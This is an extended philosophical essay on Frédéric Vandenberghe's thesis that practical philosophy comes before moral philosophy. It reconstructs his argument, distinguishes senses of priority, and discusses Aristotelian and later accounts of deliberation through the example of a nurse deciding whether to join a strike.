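# Practical Philosophy Before Moral Philosophy: The Argument from Actors Who Deliberate and Evaluate

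## The claim, its terms and the argument for it

Practical philosophy is the study of human action and the norms that bear on it. Moral philosophy is the study of what is right, wrong, good and just in conduct, and of how anyone could justify judgements about these. Many philosophers use the two names almost interchangeably. In *A Sociologia como uma Filosofia Prática e Moral (e vice versa)* ("Sociology as a Practical and Moral Philosophy, and Vice Versa"), the sociologist Frédéric Vandenberghe (2015) writes that the two belong together, but that insofar as moral philosophy "presupposes an actor who deliberates and evaluates, practical philosophy comes first". An actor here is someone who does things for reasons. Deliberation is reasoning about what to do, and evaluation is judging ends, desires or conduct as better or worse, worthy or unworthy.

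The fullest text is the 2015 article, a fifty-page essay in the Brazilian journal *Sociologias* that is free to read and grew out of graduate courses Vandenberghe taught in Rio. Two English articles followed. *Sociology as Moral Philosophy (and Vice Versa)* (Vandenberghe 2017) repeats the thesis that sociology continues the tradition of practical and moral philosophy by other means, and the attack on Max Weber's demand that scientists keep their value judgements out of their science. The passage on practical philosophy, including the sentence that says it comes before moral philosophy, went into a 2018 article in *Theory, Culture & Society*. The journal printed that article as "Sociology as Practical Philosophy and Moral Science", although Vandenberghe lists it in *Publications* as "Sociology as Practical Philosophy (and vice versa)".

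Vandenberghe is writing for sceptical social scientists. In the 2018 article he describes colleagues who distrust appeals to classic philosophers they have not read, and who doubt that anyone can, or should, look for rational foundations for normative principles. He thinks their position is awkward, because sociologists denounce racism, exploitation and inequality all the time but leave it to philosophers to say what is wrong with them. He asks drily whether we are not all against exploitation, rape and murder. Nearly everyone in the discipline would grant that sociology has some normative project, but few would agree to spell it out.

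The sentence about priority plays a modest part in the passage. Vandenberghe has just endorsed a programme of the French sociologist Philippe Chanial, who wants social science to ask what ends people collectively wish to give to social life, and to judge forms of human relations accordingly. Vandenberghe says that a proper footing for this programme requires rethinking sociology as both moral philosophy and practical philosophy. The sentence about priority comes next, followed immediately by a definition. Vandenberghe therefore supports the ordering with only a single subordinate clause, and readers who want to know whether it holds have to supply the steps of the argument themselves.

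### Knowing, making and acting

"Practical" has a technical sense that goes back to Aristotle. In the *Metaphysics*, he sorts all thought into theoretical, productive and practical, and asks where the change that each concerns begins. Natural things have the source of their movement in themselves. The source of things made is the maker's reason, art or skill, and the source of things done is the will of the person who does them. Mathematics, physics and theology are theoretical. According to the reference article *Aristotle on knowledge*, their purpose is truth through contemplation, whereas the purpose of a productive discipline is to make something.

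In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes making from acting by their ends. The two are easy to confuse because both concern things that could be otherwise. A shipwright works to produce a ship, which is separate from the work. Someone who keeps a promise produces no separate thing, because acting well is itself the end. Aristotle adds that deliberate error counts differently in each. A potter who spoils a pot on purpose is better at the art than one who spoils it by accident, because he has the skill, but a person who does wrong knowingly is worse than one who does it by mistake.

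Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the excellence that belongs to acting, and it consists in deliberating well about how to live and act. Aristotle counts household management, legislation and politics among its kinds, and divides politics into a deliberative and a judicial part. His "practical" therefore covers ethics, law and the running of a home or a city, and its central activity is a person working out what to do. Later writers sometimes took over this range of subjects and sometimes the activity.

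German universities mostly still define practical philosophy by its subject matter. Leipzig University's *Practical philosophy* page describes the field as an enquiry into the human being as one who feels, wills and acts, "who is subject to moral laws and produces forms of community". That description includes ethics. Crespo, who writes on the foundations of economics, focuses instead on the activity of reasoning, in which theoretical reason gives rise to beliefs about matters of fact and practical reason gives rise to actions. A philosopher who studies practical reason this way asks how people get from a situation and some aims to doing something, and treats whether those aims are good as a separate question.

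Crespo also points out that theoretical reason can study actions, which matters for sociology. One may study what people do to understand how it fits together, or think about what to do in order to organize one's own actions. Only the second is practical in Aristotle's sense. A sociologist who records how nurses decide which patient to see first has knowledge about a practice, while a nurse making that decision is exercising practical knowledge. The claim that the sociologist's knowledge is also practical needs an argument.

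The meaning of "moral" has varied just as much. Halewood (2026), in *Is Sociology a Moral Science*, traces the word from David Hume and John Stuart Mill, who used "moral science" to mean a science of human nature, to Émile Durkheim, who used "moral" to mean what a society treats as obligatory. None of the three used the word mainly to mean a set of judgments about conduct. Vandenberghe relies on this history. He notes that *Geisteswissenschaften*, the German name for the human sciences, began as a translation of Mill's "moral sciences", and he cites the American sociologist Robert Bellah and colleagues, who point out that until fairly recently universities taught most of what is now social science under the name of moral philosophy.

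Immanuel Kant defined moral philosophy much more narrowly. In the preface to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he split ethics into a rational part, which he called moral philosophy, and an empirical part, practical anthropology, and insisted on keeping everything empirical out of the rational part. Vandenberghe says in a footnote that he proposes exactly the opposite. He wants to overcome the separation of philosophy from science and of the normative from the descriptive. He also uses "moral" and "ethical" as synonyms, though he knows that others, such as Hegel, have distinguished them. Hegel separated abstract morality (*Moralität*) from ethical life (*Sittlichkeit*), the norms found in a society's customs and institutions.

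### Vandenberghe's definition of practical philosophy

Vandenberghe uses "practical philosophy" to mean a range of normative disciplines, starting with philosophical ethics, politics and law, followed by psychology, economics, anthropology and sociology. These disciplines share two questions. "What should we do?" concerns which norms of action are valid, and "How should we live?" concerns ends. He defines a practical discipline as one whose practitioners knowingly continue the Aristotelian, Kantian and Hegelian traditions of moral philosophy, and ask how people can ground their answers to these questions rationally and support them with principles, norms and values that a community shares.

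He then says more generally that practical philosophy includes all the human disciplines that investigate practices, and he explains "practices" in three ways, one for each tradition. For Aristotle, practices are actions aimed at a goal, where the actor reasons about means and ends together to settle both. For Kant, they are actions done from duty, on maxims (the rules an actor personally acts on) that satisfy conditions of objectivity, universality and freedom. For Hegel, they are principles of value that have become actual in institutions and social practices.

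When a man repays a loan that his friend has forgotten, an Aristotelian would look at how repaying fits the life he wants to lead, which includes friends. A Kantian would examine the rule he acts on and whether everyone could act on the contrary rule. A Hegelian would point to the customs of lending and friendship without which there would be nothing to repay. All three descriptions can be true of the same repayment, but they have different objects. The Aristotelian and Kantian clauses of the definition describe kinds of action, while the Hegelian clause describes principles and their institutional form. The traditions also disagree about what matters. Vandenberghe reports that for Kant morality has nothing to do with the pursuit of happiness, which for Aristotle is its whole point. The definition is more useful as a summary of what the European tradition has counted as practice than as a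 criterion for deciding new cases.

Economics may look out of place on the map, but Vandenberghe defends its inclusion on the grounds that it was a small part of ethics and politics until the Scottish Enlightenment. Its name comes from *oikos*, the Greek for household, and its talk of "goods" once referred to the sensible ordering of a home whose head was pursuing a happy life. This account fits Aristotle, who counted household management as a kind of practical wisdom. It fits less well with a modern theory of markets that takes people's ends as given. Vandenberghe writes that a theory of society counts as practical sociology if its conception of action leaves room for the determination of ends and does not reduce action to its instrumental or strategic side. Much of rational choice theory, which models people as choosing efficient means to whatever they happen to prefer, would fail that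 condition.

Crespo's distinction raises the question of how the sociologist's knowledge becomes practical. Vandenberghe answers that the sociologist's theory formalises what ordinary actors already know. He describes practical philosophy as knowledge that people use directly in deciding on and carrying out a course of action, under uncertainty and where others may ask them for a justification. He distinguishes it from both theory and technique. This describes well what the nurse on the ward knows. It is less clear whether that knowledge stays practical once it is formalised and written up, because the person writing it up does not have to make decisions about patients.

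A few paragraphs later he again redefines practical philosophy, this time as the disciplines that investigate everything people can change through transformative actions and practices. This suits his interest in social change, but it also includes hydraulics, farming and medicine, since people can change rivers, wheat and blood pressure by acting on them. Aristotle would have classed those disciplines under making. His class of things that could be otherwise contains both what people make and what they do, and the new definition covers the whole class. The earlier definition, with its questions about norms and ends, is the one that matters for the argument about priority.

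### Four features of action

Knowledge of this sort can guide action from within only if action has certain features. Vandenberghe briefly describes four. To illustrate them, suppose a nurse has given a patient the wrong dose, without causing harm, and is deciding whether to telephone the family.

*Reflexivity* is the capacity of a subject to think of itself as an object. Vandenberghe connects it with "internal conversations". The nurse has such a conversation when she thinks of herself as the one who misread the chart and wonders what sort of nurse would keep quiet.

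*Intentionality*, as he uses the word, concerns how an act's purpose helps make it the kind of act it is. A call to the family is a confession if the caller aims to own up, but a routine update if the aim is to confirm visiting times.

*Normativity* is the justification of an act by reference to evaluative discourses, which supply the act's motives and ends. If a colleague asks the nurse why she rang, she can say that the family had a right to know, and that reason may also be what moved her.

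*Humanity* is the least familiar of the four. Vandenberghe uses it to mean a living relation of part to whole, an idea he takes from the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey. This relation connects the individual to a wider community, which ideally includes everyone with whom one could exchange reasons. The nurse answers to the ward, to the profession and to anyone else who might ask her the question.

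Of the capacities named in the sentence about priority, deliberation draws mainly on reflexivity and intentionality, and evaluation draws on normativity. Humanity has no counterpart in that sentence, which mentions only a single actor. Vandenberghe plainly does not think of actors as solitary, so the omission is probably due to the sentence's brevity, but an argument built from that sentence alone will not cover community unless someone adds it.

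A second difficulty matters more for the question of order. Vandenberghe writes that the four features together help constitute social actions *as moral actions*. Earlier in the same article, he denies that all actions are moral by definition and gives most economic actions as examples that are neither moral nor immoral. The two statements agree if "moral" in the first has the old broad sense of Mill's moral sciences, roughly "human and meaningful". If it has the narrower sense, a full account of action already contains the materials of morality, and it is hard to say that the study of action comes before the study of morals.

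### The argument in steps

The sentence contains a reason ("presupposes an actor who deliberates and evaluates") and a conclusion ("practical philosophy comes first"). The conclusion follows from the reason only with at least four premises. The numbered version is a reconstruction, as Vandenberghe does not set out the steps, and he might not accept all of them as worded.

1. Moral philosophers tell actors what they ought to do, and judge what actors have done.
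2. Only a being that deliberates and evaluates can be the subject of such advice and such judgements.
3. Practical philosophy is the study of deliberation and evaluation.
4. What a discipline presupposes comes before it.

Therefore practical philosophy comes before moral philosophy.

Premise 1 is true of much of moral philosophy, but not all of it. Vandenberghe's own list of the questions that occupy moral philosophers includes how one should behave in a given situation, which is clearly addressed to an actor. But it also includes whether justice has priority over the good, and whether one can be a cognitivist in ethics, someone who holds that moral judgements can be true or false. A person can work on these last two questions without advising or blaming anyone. The words "insofar as" in the original sentence limit the claim of priority to moral philosophy that does presuppose an actor. That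 still covers most of what a social scientist would want from the subject, since complaints about exploitation are complaints about what somebody is doing.

Premise 2 of the reconstruction follows a very old line of thought. Aristotle holds that action originates in choice, and choice in desire together with reasoning towards an end; he says the lower animals have sensation "but no share in action". Ordinary blame also fits the premise, since nobody blames a flood. But the premise is plausible only if "deliberates and evaluates" describes a capacity. People blame a driver who runs a red light while daydreaming because she was able to think and did not. If the premise required actual deliberation before each act, it would excuse thoughtless people and conflict with the evidence on how rarely people stop to think.

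The argument needs an unstated assumption to get from the fourth premise to the conclusion. Vandenberghe says that moral philosophy presupposes an *actor*, but the conclusion ranks two disciplines. To reach it, one has to add that when a field of study presupposes a thing, the study of that thing comes before the field. Aristotle reasons similarly in the *Metaphysics*, where the rank of a science depends on the rank of its object. He says that physics would be the first science if there were no substances apart from natural ones, but that if there is an eternal and immovable substance, the science of it must be prior and must be "first philosophy". Aristotle's use of this pattern doesn't prove that it holds in general. Gardening, for example, presupposes soil, but most gardeners manage without soil science.

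That leaves premise 3, and the phrase "comes before", both of which have more than one meaning.

### Four ways of coming first

In the *Categories*, Aristotle distinguishes five senses of "prior". One thing can be prior to another because it is older. It can be prior because the other cannot exist without it, while it can exist without the other. One is prior to two in this sense, since if there are two there must be one, but there can be one without there being two. A thing can also come earlier in some order, as letters come before syllables, or be more honoured, a use Aristotle finds far-fetched. Finally, it can be the cause of something with which it always occurs. A man exists if and only if the statement that he exists is true, but his existence is prior because it makes the statement true, and not the reverse.

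Someone who says "practical philosophy comes first" could mean it in four senses, leaving aside age and honour, which Vandenberghe's claim does not concern. These four senses partly overlap with Aristotle's list.

One concept has **conceptual priority** over another if understanding the second requires understanding the first, but not the reverse. Nobody can understand what a widow is without knowing what a marriage is, but a child may understand marriage without ever having heard of widows. On this reading, the claim is that one cannot understand "she wronged him" without understanding what it is to do something for a reason, but can understand doing something for a reason without any notion of wronging. The first part seems safe. The second depends on what it means to say that an actor *evaluates*. If evaluating means judging conduct as worthy or unworthy, it may already involve some moral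 notions.

**Explanatory priority** concerns what makes a thing the thing it is. Peacocke (2020), in *What is involved in the primacy of metaphysics?*, defines A as explanatorily prior to B when the correct account of what individuates B mentions A, and the correct account of A does not mention B. For example, an account of what makes a liquid water has to mention hydrogen, but an account of hydrogen can leave water out. People understood the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone had heard of hydrogen, so what comes first in explanation need not be understood first. On this reading, Vandenberghe makes the ambitious claim that the account of what makes an act wrong, or a duty a duty, has to mention actors who deliberate and evaluate, and that one can say what deliberation and evaluation are without mentioning right and wrong.

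**Justificatory priority** concerns which claims one needs as grounds for which others. It can run in the opposite direction from explanation. When an auditor concludes from missing receipts that the treasurer has been stealing, the theft explains why the receipts are missing, but the missing receipts justify the belief in the theft. The blog post *reversing metaphysical and epistemic* (2009) gives one case where such a reversal is reasonable and one where it is not. The philosopher David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real and concrete as this one, so that the possibility of talking donkeys consists in there being a world that contains one. Someone who agrees with Lewis can still reasonably say that he knows about the donkey because he first knew that talking donkeys are possible. A utilitarian holds that acts are wrong because of their effects on happiness, but it would be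 absurd for her to infer how murdering Bob would affect long-run happiness from her knowledge that murder is wrong. In her case, what comes first in explanation must also come first in justification.

The relation between practical and moral philosophy might resemble Lewis's case. People are surer that torture is wrong than they are of any theory of deliberation. A philosopher could therefore use the wrongness of torture to test such a theory, while holding that facts about deliberating actors explain why torture is wrong. Practical philosophy would then be first in explanation and moral philosophy first in justification, and a social scientist would be mistaken to look for *grounds* in the theory of action.

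**Priority in the order of inquiry** concerns what to study first, and it is the sense in Aristotle's example of letters and syllables. Here too, what comes first need not come first in the other senses. Gregor Mendel worked out ratios of inheritance in peas in the 1860s, but biologists did not identify the molecule that explains them until the following century, so what is prior in explanation was discovered later. In this sense, the present claim is advice to settle what action and deliberation are, or at least make a start on them, before taking up ethics. The advice would be sound if mistakes about action regularly led to mistakes in ethics, whatever the truth about concepts or grounds.

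The Portuguese phrase is *vem primeiro*, "comes first", which doesn't specify the sense in which practical philosophy is first. Vandenberghe's stated aim suggests that it comes first in justification, since he tells sociologists that their normative principles can have rational foundations. A very deflationary reader could take the phrase to mean only the order of the article, which treats practical philosophy in one section and the history of moral philosophy in the next.

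### A whole before its part, or a disputable thesis

The remaining problem is that "practical philosophy" in premise 3 has two senses. In the wide sense, it covers all the disciplines that study human practice and its norms, including ethics, politics, law and the social sciences. In the narrow sense, it is the theory of action and of reasoning about what to do. Vandenberghe clearly defines it in the wide sense, since philosophical ethics is first in his list of practical disciplines.

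On the wide reading, the claim says that ethics, politics, law and the social sciences taken together come before ethics. This is harmless if it only means that a classification names the whole field before its parts, but it cannot be right as a claim about dependence, because ethics would have to come before itself. The argument does not support it either. Even if moral philosophy presupposes the study of deliberation, and that study belongs to practical philosophy in the wide sense, it does not follow that the whole of practical philosophy comes first. Surgery presupposes anatomy, which is a part of medicine, but it does not follow that the whole of medicine, including surgery, comes before surgery.

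The definition also makes the order hard to maintain because it identifies the practical disciplines as those that continue certain traditions of *moral philosophy*. If one needs moral philosophy in order to say what practical philosophy is, then by Peacocke's test moral philosophy has the better claim to explanatory priority. In 2015 Vandenberghe treated ethics as part of practical philosophy, but he has since reversed the boundaries. In *Sociology as the Continuation of Moral Philosophy by Other Means* (2023), a short essay for the International Sociological Association's magazine, *Global Dialogue*, he wrote that moral philosophy in the broad sense includes practical philosophy, along with political philosophy and the philosophy of history. The change is not a fault, since the meanings of both terms have shifted over time, but it does suggest that little of importance can depend on which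 broad term includes the other.

On the narrow reading, the claim is substantive. A theory of action and practical reasoning can in principle describe, without judging burglary, how a burglar weighs the risk of a dog against the value of the silver and decides to enter by the back window. If such a theory is possible, and if moral philosophers rely on its subject matter whenever they advise or blame, then it is at least a candidate for coming first. Premise 3 holds on this reading, provided that the narrow field includes evaluation as well as deliberation. The conclusion also does not put a whole before its part.

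A reasonable person can also deny this thesis. They may doubt that evaluation, in particular, can be described in morally neutral terms, or hold that people become deliberating actors only inside institutions that already have norms. Even Aristotle, Vandenberghe's main source for the practical tradition, does not clearly support him. Aristotle says that choice cannot exist "without reason and intellect or without a moral state", meaning a state of character. If so, studying how people choose requires studying character from the outset, and Aristotle placed the study of character in ethics. The feature Vandenberghe himself calls normativity, in which evaluative discourses supply motives and ends, also suggests that the study of choice needs ethics from the outset.

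The following sections test the narrow reading, that the theory of action and of reasoning about what to do comes before the theory of right, wrong, good and just. They treat the four senses of "first" separately because evidence for one may not be evidence for another. For example, a sociologist might learn that "unjust" is unintelligible without the idea of an actor. She would then know something about the word, but she would still have no reason to offer an employer who asks what is unjust about the wages he pays. To answer him, she would need practical philosophy to come first in justification, which is the strongest reading of the claim and the hardest to establish.

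## How an actor deliberates

According to Premise 2, only a being that deliberates and evaluates can be the subject of moral advice and judgement. To see what deliberating involves, suppose a hospital nurse, Ines, has to decide by Thursday whether to join a one-day strike. The union wants better pay and a legal minimum number of nurses on each ward. If Ines joins, the twenty-eight patients on her surgical ward will have three nurses that day instead of the usual five.

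Ines deliberates about whether to strike if she sees the choice as hers and still open, and reasons in order to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* similarly describes practical reasoning as aimed at deciding what to do and, when it succeeds, ending in an intention. This aim distinguishes deliberation from other things Ines might do with the same facts.

Ines might calculate that three nurses would have more than nine patients each, and five nurses fewer than six. Those numbers may matter a great deal to her decision, but anyone could do the sum, including people with nothing to decide. This contrast between calculating and deliberating is modern. Cammack (2013) points out in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* that Aristotle equated the two, though he had in mind calculating whether to do this or that. Ines might also wish that the government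 would give way on Wednesday. Aristotle says that people can wish for immortality, or for a particular athlete to win, but choose only what they think their own efforts could bring about.

After the strike, a journalist may ask Ines why she joined. Brown (2024), in *The Use of Reason*, distinguishes the activity of reasoning, which takes time and sometimes effort, from a rationale, which is what someone offers in answer to "Why are you doing that?" Ines may give a tidy rationale even if she spent three evenings going back over the same considerations. She could also give a good rationale for something she did without deliberating, such as catching a patient who stumbled, so a good answer to the journalist is poor evidence that she deliberated.

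### Aristotle's account, from the end to the first step

Aristotle concludes that people can deliberate about things they can do, especially where it is unclear how those things will turn out, as in medicine, money-making and navigation. He reaches this conclusion by ruling out everything else. No sensible person deliberates about the diagonal of a square, which cannot be otherwise, or about the solstices, which always happen in the same way. Rain varies, and people find treasure by chance, but nobody's deliberation affects either. He also rules out most human affairs, since no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians, and the past, since nobody can now choose to have sacked Troy.

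Ines can therefore deliberate about joining this strike, but not about whether it will rain on the picket line or whether to have joined last year's strike. Aristotle also counts what our friends could do for us as, in a sense, within our power, so she can deliberate about asking a friend who is working on Thursday to watch over a particular patient.

The actor reasons backwards. She assumes an end and asks what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until she reaches something she can do. Suppose Ines takes it as settled that she wants a ward with enough nurses. A legal minimum would secure that. The government might concede a minimum if the strike is large, and the strike will be large if enough nurses tell the union they are coming. Ines can tell the union now by answering a text message. She then acts in the reverse order, starting with the message. If she finds several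 routes, Aristotle says, she considers which is easiest and best, and if she comes to an impossible step, she gives up that search. She must simply perceive some facts, as a cook sees whether the bread is baked, because she would never finish if she had to deliberate about those too.

Aristotle compares this search to analysing a geometrical construction. Jagannathan (2017), in *The Labors of Wisdom*, illustrates the comparison with the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, which asks for an equilateral triangle on a given line. The geometer draws a circle around each end of the line, with the line as radius, and joins both ends to a point where the circles cross. The geometer had no procedure for coming up with the circles, and the answer has to be an equilateral triangle, not just something that helps to produce one. Jagannathan concludes that ethical deliberation is an open-ended search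 for an action that realises the actor's end. On his view, finding causes, comparing options and making an aim more definite can all be parts of the search, but none is the whole of it.

The philosopher Callard also takes the geometry seriously and draws a sharper contrast between Aristotle and contemporary accounts. Contemporary accounts, she writes, treat deliberation as checking whether a proposed action is permissible or whether there is a better one. Aristotle's deliberator derives an action from a fixed end, in a process she calls "neither reflective nor evaluative". If she is right, Vandenberghe's phrase "deliberates and evaluates" refers to two separate capacities, and an actor could in principle have one without the other.

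A successful search leads to choice, which Aristotle defines as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". If Ines concludes that she should go to work on Thursday and then stays in bed because it is warm, she acts on appetite and against her choice, but still voluntarily. Aristotle says that children and animals act voluntarily without choosing, as do people who act on the spur of the moment. Since he attaches praise and blame to what is voluntary, Ines may deserve blame for snapping at a patient even though she never decided to. This is another reason to read premise 2 as requiring only the capacity to deliberate.

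Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom, or excellence in deliberating, from several things that resemble it. A manager who works out exactly which nurses to frighten so that the strike collapses has reasoned correctly to his goal, but Aristotle would say he has got himself a great evil. Someone can also reach the right conclusion by a false step, as Ines would if she misread the rota but still judged rightly that her patients would be safe. Timing matters too, since a right answer that Ines reaches only on Friday is of little use to her. Brown adds that reasoning well depends partly on remembering and noticing things. Following rules of inference won't ensure that Ines remembers, for example, that two of her patients are due to go home on Wednesday.

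Aristotle also holds that virtue gives people the right goal and practical wisdom gives them the right means to it. Deliberating well therefore depends on good character, but premise 2 does not require people to deliberate well. People also blame those who deliberate badly, probably more often than those who deliberate well.

### Whether anyone deliberates about ends

Ines's search began from an end she took as settled, and Aristotle seems to say that every search does. "We deliberate not about ends but about means", he writes. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. If finding means is all that reason does in action, it seems only to help people get whatever they happen to want. David Hume drew that conclusion, and many readers of Aristotle have wanted to show that Aristotle is not committed to it.

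An obvious reply is that the doctor must have deliberated earlier, when she wondered whether to take up medicine. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai went further in a paper from the early 1960s, *Deliberation is of Ends*, whose title directly contradicts Aristotle. Cammack reports that Kolnai's examples of ends include buying a dress, visiting a friend and winning a prize. Kolnai holds that such ends serve broad concerns, which he calls "themes" or "interests". Cammack observes that this brings him closer to Aristotle than the title suggests. Kolnai's ends are means to his themes, and Aristotle never denied that people deliberate about means.

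David Wiggins reads Aristotle's Greek differently. The phrase that translators render as "means" is literally "things towards the end", and Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that it covers two relations. A drug is a means to relieving pain because it causes the relief. Other things are constituents of an end, because having them counts as achieving it, in part or in full. If Ines sits with a frightened patient before an operation, her sitting there is part of caring for him, not a cause of some later care. Wiggins thinks that most ordinary deliberation concerns constituents. People want a satisfying profession or an amusing evening, and struggle to see what would count as one. In a passage that Cammack quotes, he calls deliberation "a search for the best specification", and says that actors cannot deliberate about means until they have one.

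This largely fits Ines's position. She already wants to care for her patients, but she could understand that aim as giving the people now on her ward the attention they need on Thursday, or as doing her part to keep patients on the ward safe over the coming years. The strike looks like a lapse in care on the first understanding, but it may be a way of caring on the second. She cannot choose between them by asking which is more effective, because each gives her a different goal.

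Richardson (1994) defends the view that people can deliberate about ends in *Ends in deliberation*, but in the next chapter, *Specifying ends*, he admits that this may look like a purely verbal victory, since a critic can grant that people revise their ends while thinking but deny that the revisions are *rational*. He begins his answer by observing that the ends and norms people start with are seldom strictly universal. Ines may believe that a nurse must never leave patients short of staff. Taken without exception, her principle would forbid the strike, but it would also forbid her to take a holiday in a busy month, which she evidently never meant. She might now specify it as a duty never to leave patients without care that cannot wait, which would allow a strike on some wards but not in intensive care.

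Ines might only be making excuses for what she wanted to do anyway. Richardson's earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes testing a new specification by how well it fits with the actor's other commitments. Ines can ask whether she would accept the same exception if the doctors used it, or if her own father were in bed nine. If she would not, she has reason to distrust it. The test does not guarantee a single answer, but it shows how reasoning could count for or against a change in an end, which the critic denied.

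Cammack, on the other hand, thinks that Aristotle meant what he said and that those who try to defend him have misunderstood him. She notes that he never uses the verb "deliberate" for enquiry into happiness, and prefers verbs meaning "consider", "search for" or "define". For him, deliberation is only one part of reason, so ends can lie outside deliberation without being irrational. In her view, human beings have flourishing as their end by nature, and a practice such as medicine comes with its own end. Majithia (2006), in *Function, Intuition and Ends in Aristotle's Ethics*, reaches a related conclusion, that people grasp ends through a kind of rational wish that resembles seeing. Kantians start from a very different view. Reath, in *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, quotes Kant's description of humanity as the "capacity to set oneself any end at all".

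Cammack also answers Wiggins, arguing that words mean what a linguistic community uses them to mean, so there is no such thing as what counts as exercise, or as an amusing evening, *for me*. On her view, a trip to the pub is a means to an amusing evening, and looking for a better definition of one is philosophy. When people dispute a profession's purpose, such as whether doctors should prolong life no matter what, the whole community has to settle it through laws and conventions.

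This is a persuasive reading of Aristotle's vocabulary, but it is less help to Ines. She can't work out from the word "care" alone whether a strike for safer staffing is consistent with caring, and the members of her profession may not agree on an answer by Thursday. She has to act on some view of the matter, and the thinking that leads her to it affects what she does as directly as any thinking about means. Calling that thinking "reflection" rather than "deliberation" makes no difference to premise 2, as long as actors can do it.

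Cammack's last, deeper argument is that reasoning about what to do must stop at something the actor did not choose. If every end were open to choice, the only answer to "why this end?" would be that the actor desired it, and she would have nothing left to reason about. But Ines does not need to question all her ends at once. She can hold her loyalty to her colleagues fixed while she works out what care requires, and on another occasion hold care fixed while she works out what loyalty requires. The argument therefore shows that some end must be fixed whenever she deliberates, but not that it must always be the same one.

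Jagannathan questions whether specifying an end is enough to settle what to do. He discusses Richardson's example of Charlene, a student who hopes to become surgeon-general, the chief public health officer of the United States. She finds that she would have to cheat in organic chemistry to have a chance of entering medical school, refuses, and comes to see law as the career for her. Jagannathan objects that Charlene has not yet decided to *do* anything. She hasn't signed up for a course or an entrance exam. Similarly, Ines could arrive at an admirable account of nursing care by Wednesday night and still not know whether to set her alarm. Specifying an end is at most part of deliberating, and an actor still needs the backward search that Aristotle described to complete it.

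### Ends with no common measure

Care is not Ines's only end, even once she has settled what it requires. The colleagues who are striking covered her shifts when her mother was ill, and she feels she owes them her support. Her family could also use the day's pay. She could score each option for all three ends and add up the scores, as an economist might suggest, but only if one unit could measure both an hour's delay in a patient's pain relief and a friend's disappointment.

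The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for whether such a unit exists. Suppose Ines thinks neither striking nor working is better. If the two were equal, any small improvement to one should make it the better option. Now suppose the hospital offers a free lunch to everyone who works on Thursday. Working is slightly better than it was, but it would be odd for Ines to think the lunch settled the question. The two options were therefore never equal, even though neither was better. They are incommensurable, meaning that no single scale ranks them.

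Jean-Paul Sartre gave a famous example of such a choice. During the German occupation of Paris, a student asked him whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French in England. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sartre used the case to cast doubt on whether reasoning can answer such questions at all. The encyclopedia article also criticizes the opposite view, that a perceptive person simply sees what to do when serious considerations conflict. It compares a special faculty for doing so to a deus ex machina.

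Ines still has a good deal of reasoning to do between those two positions. She can check whether her ends conflict as badly as they seemed to. Perhaps supporting her colleagues only requires not undermining the strike, in which case she could strike and volunteer for whatever emergency cover the union has agreed. She can also rule options out. Calling in sick would deceive her colleagues without helping the patients, and walking out halfway through a shift would be worse than either striking or working. She may still be left with two options, with good reasons for each and nothing to rank them, and she then has to commit to one. Sartre was right that reasoning may not settle that final choice, but it has determined which two options she is choosing between.

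### Deciding and predicting

Throughout the week Ines has treated the question as open. Immanuel Kant argued in the third section of the *Groundwork* that anyone who reasons about what to do must treat it as open, and that a rational being can act only "under the idea of freedom", because people cannot think of their own reason as consciously taking its judgements from somewhere else. If Ines believed that her upbringing would send her to the picket line whatever she concluded, she would have no use for a conclusion. Kant's argument is about how she must regard her decision while making it. It does not show that the decision has no causes, and he did not offer it as a theoretical proof of freedom.

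Philosophers disagree about whether an actor needs more than one possible option in order to deliberate. Cammack reads Aristotle as saying that she needs at least two. Jagannathan, following the Aristotle scholar Karen Nielsen, thinks this requirement comes from debates between the Stoics and Aristotle's followers centuries after Aristotle. He suggests that the Latin root of "deliberation", *libra* (a pair of scales), has encouraged people to imagine weighing options, whereas the Greek word brings to mind a council ratifying a proposal.

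Kant's point holds under a weaker condition. Suppose the union called off the strike an hour ago and nobody has told Ines. Striking is no longer possible, but she can deliberate about it as seriously as before. She only has to *believe* that what she does depends on what she decides. She can believe this even if she thinks that every decision has causes, because her deliberation may be one of those causes.

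Predicting a choice differs from making it. Rosa bets a colleague that Ines will strike, because Ines joined the last three strikes. Ines has the same evidence and may agree that the bet is a good one, but having joined those strikes gives her no reason to join this one. Aristotle makes a similar distinction between opinion and choice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that we assess opinions by whether they are true and choices by whether they are good, and that some people with fairly good opinions make bad choices.

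Ines can use a prediction about herself, but only as a fact to plan around. If she knows that she gives in whenever Rosa argues with her, she may make up her mind before Rosa comes on shift. If she lets the prediction settle the matter, she has stopped deliberating and is waiting to see what she does. Once she has decided, she can tell Rosa "I'm going on strike". This will sound like a forecast, but she knows it from having decided, not from her record. If she then turns up for work, people will say that she changed her mind or lost her nerve, not that she forecast badly. Bernard Williams was describing this standpoint when he insisted that practical deliberation is always in the first person. A sociologist whose model gives an eighty per cent chance that nurses like Ines will strike has improved on Rosa's bet, and may tell Ines something useful about how large the strike will be, but Ines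 still has to decide whether to join it.

### What premise 2 requires of an actor

Advice about whether to strike would be useless to someone who could not treat the decision as up to her or work out how to carry it out. Premise 2 therefore requires at least the standpoint Kant described and the ability to reason from ends to means. It does not require practical wisdom. It also does not require skill with incommensurable ends, because an actor with a single end could do wrong without ever facing a conflict between ends.

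The harder case is the ability to work out what an end consists in. Suppose another nurse, Karl, wants only to have as much money as possible by the age of sixty. He compares the lost day's pay with the rise the union might win, and decides to strike. Karl is a pure means–end reasoner, purposively rational in Max Weber's terms. He never has to ask what his end consists in, because it is just an amount of money. Few people have such a definite end. If Wiggins is right, a means–end reasoner who wanted a good life could not begin to deliberate until someone had told him what would count as a good life.

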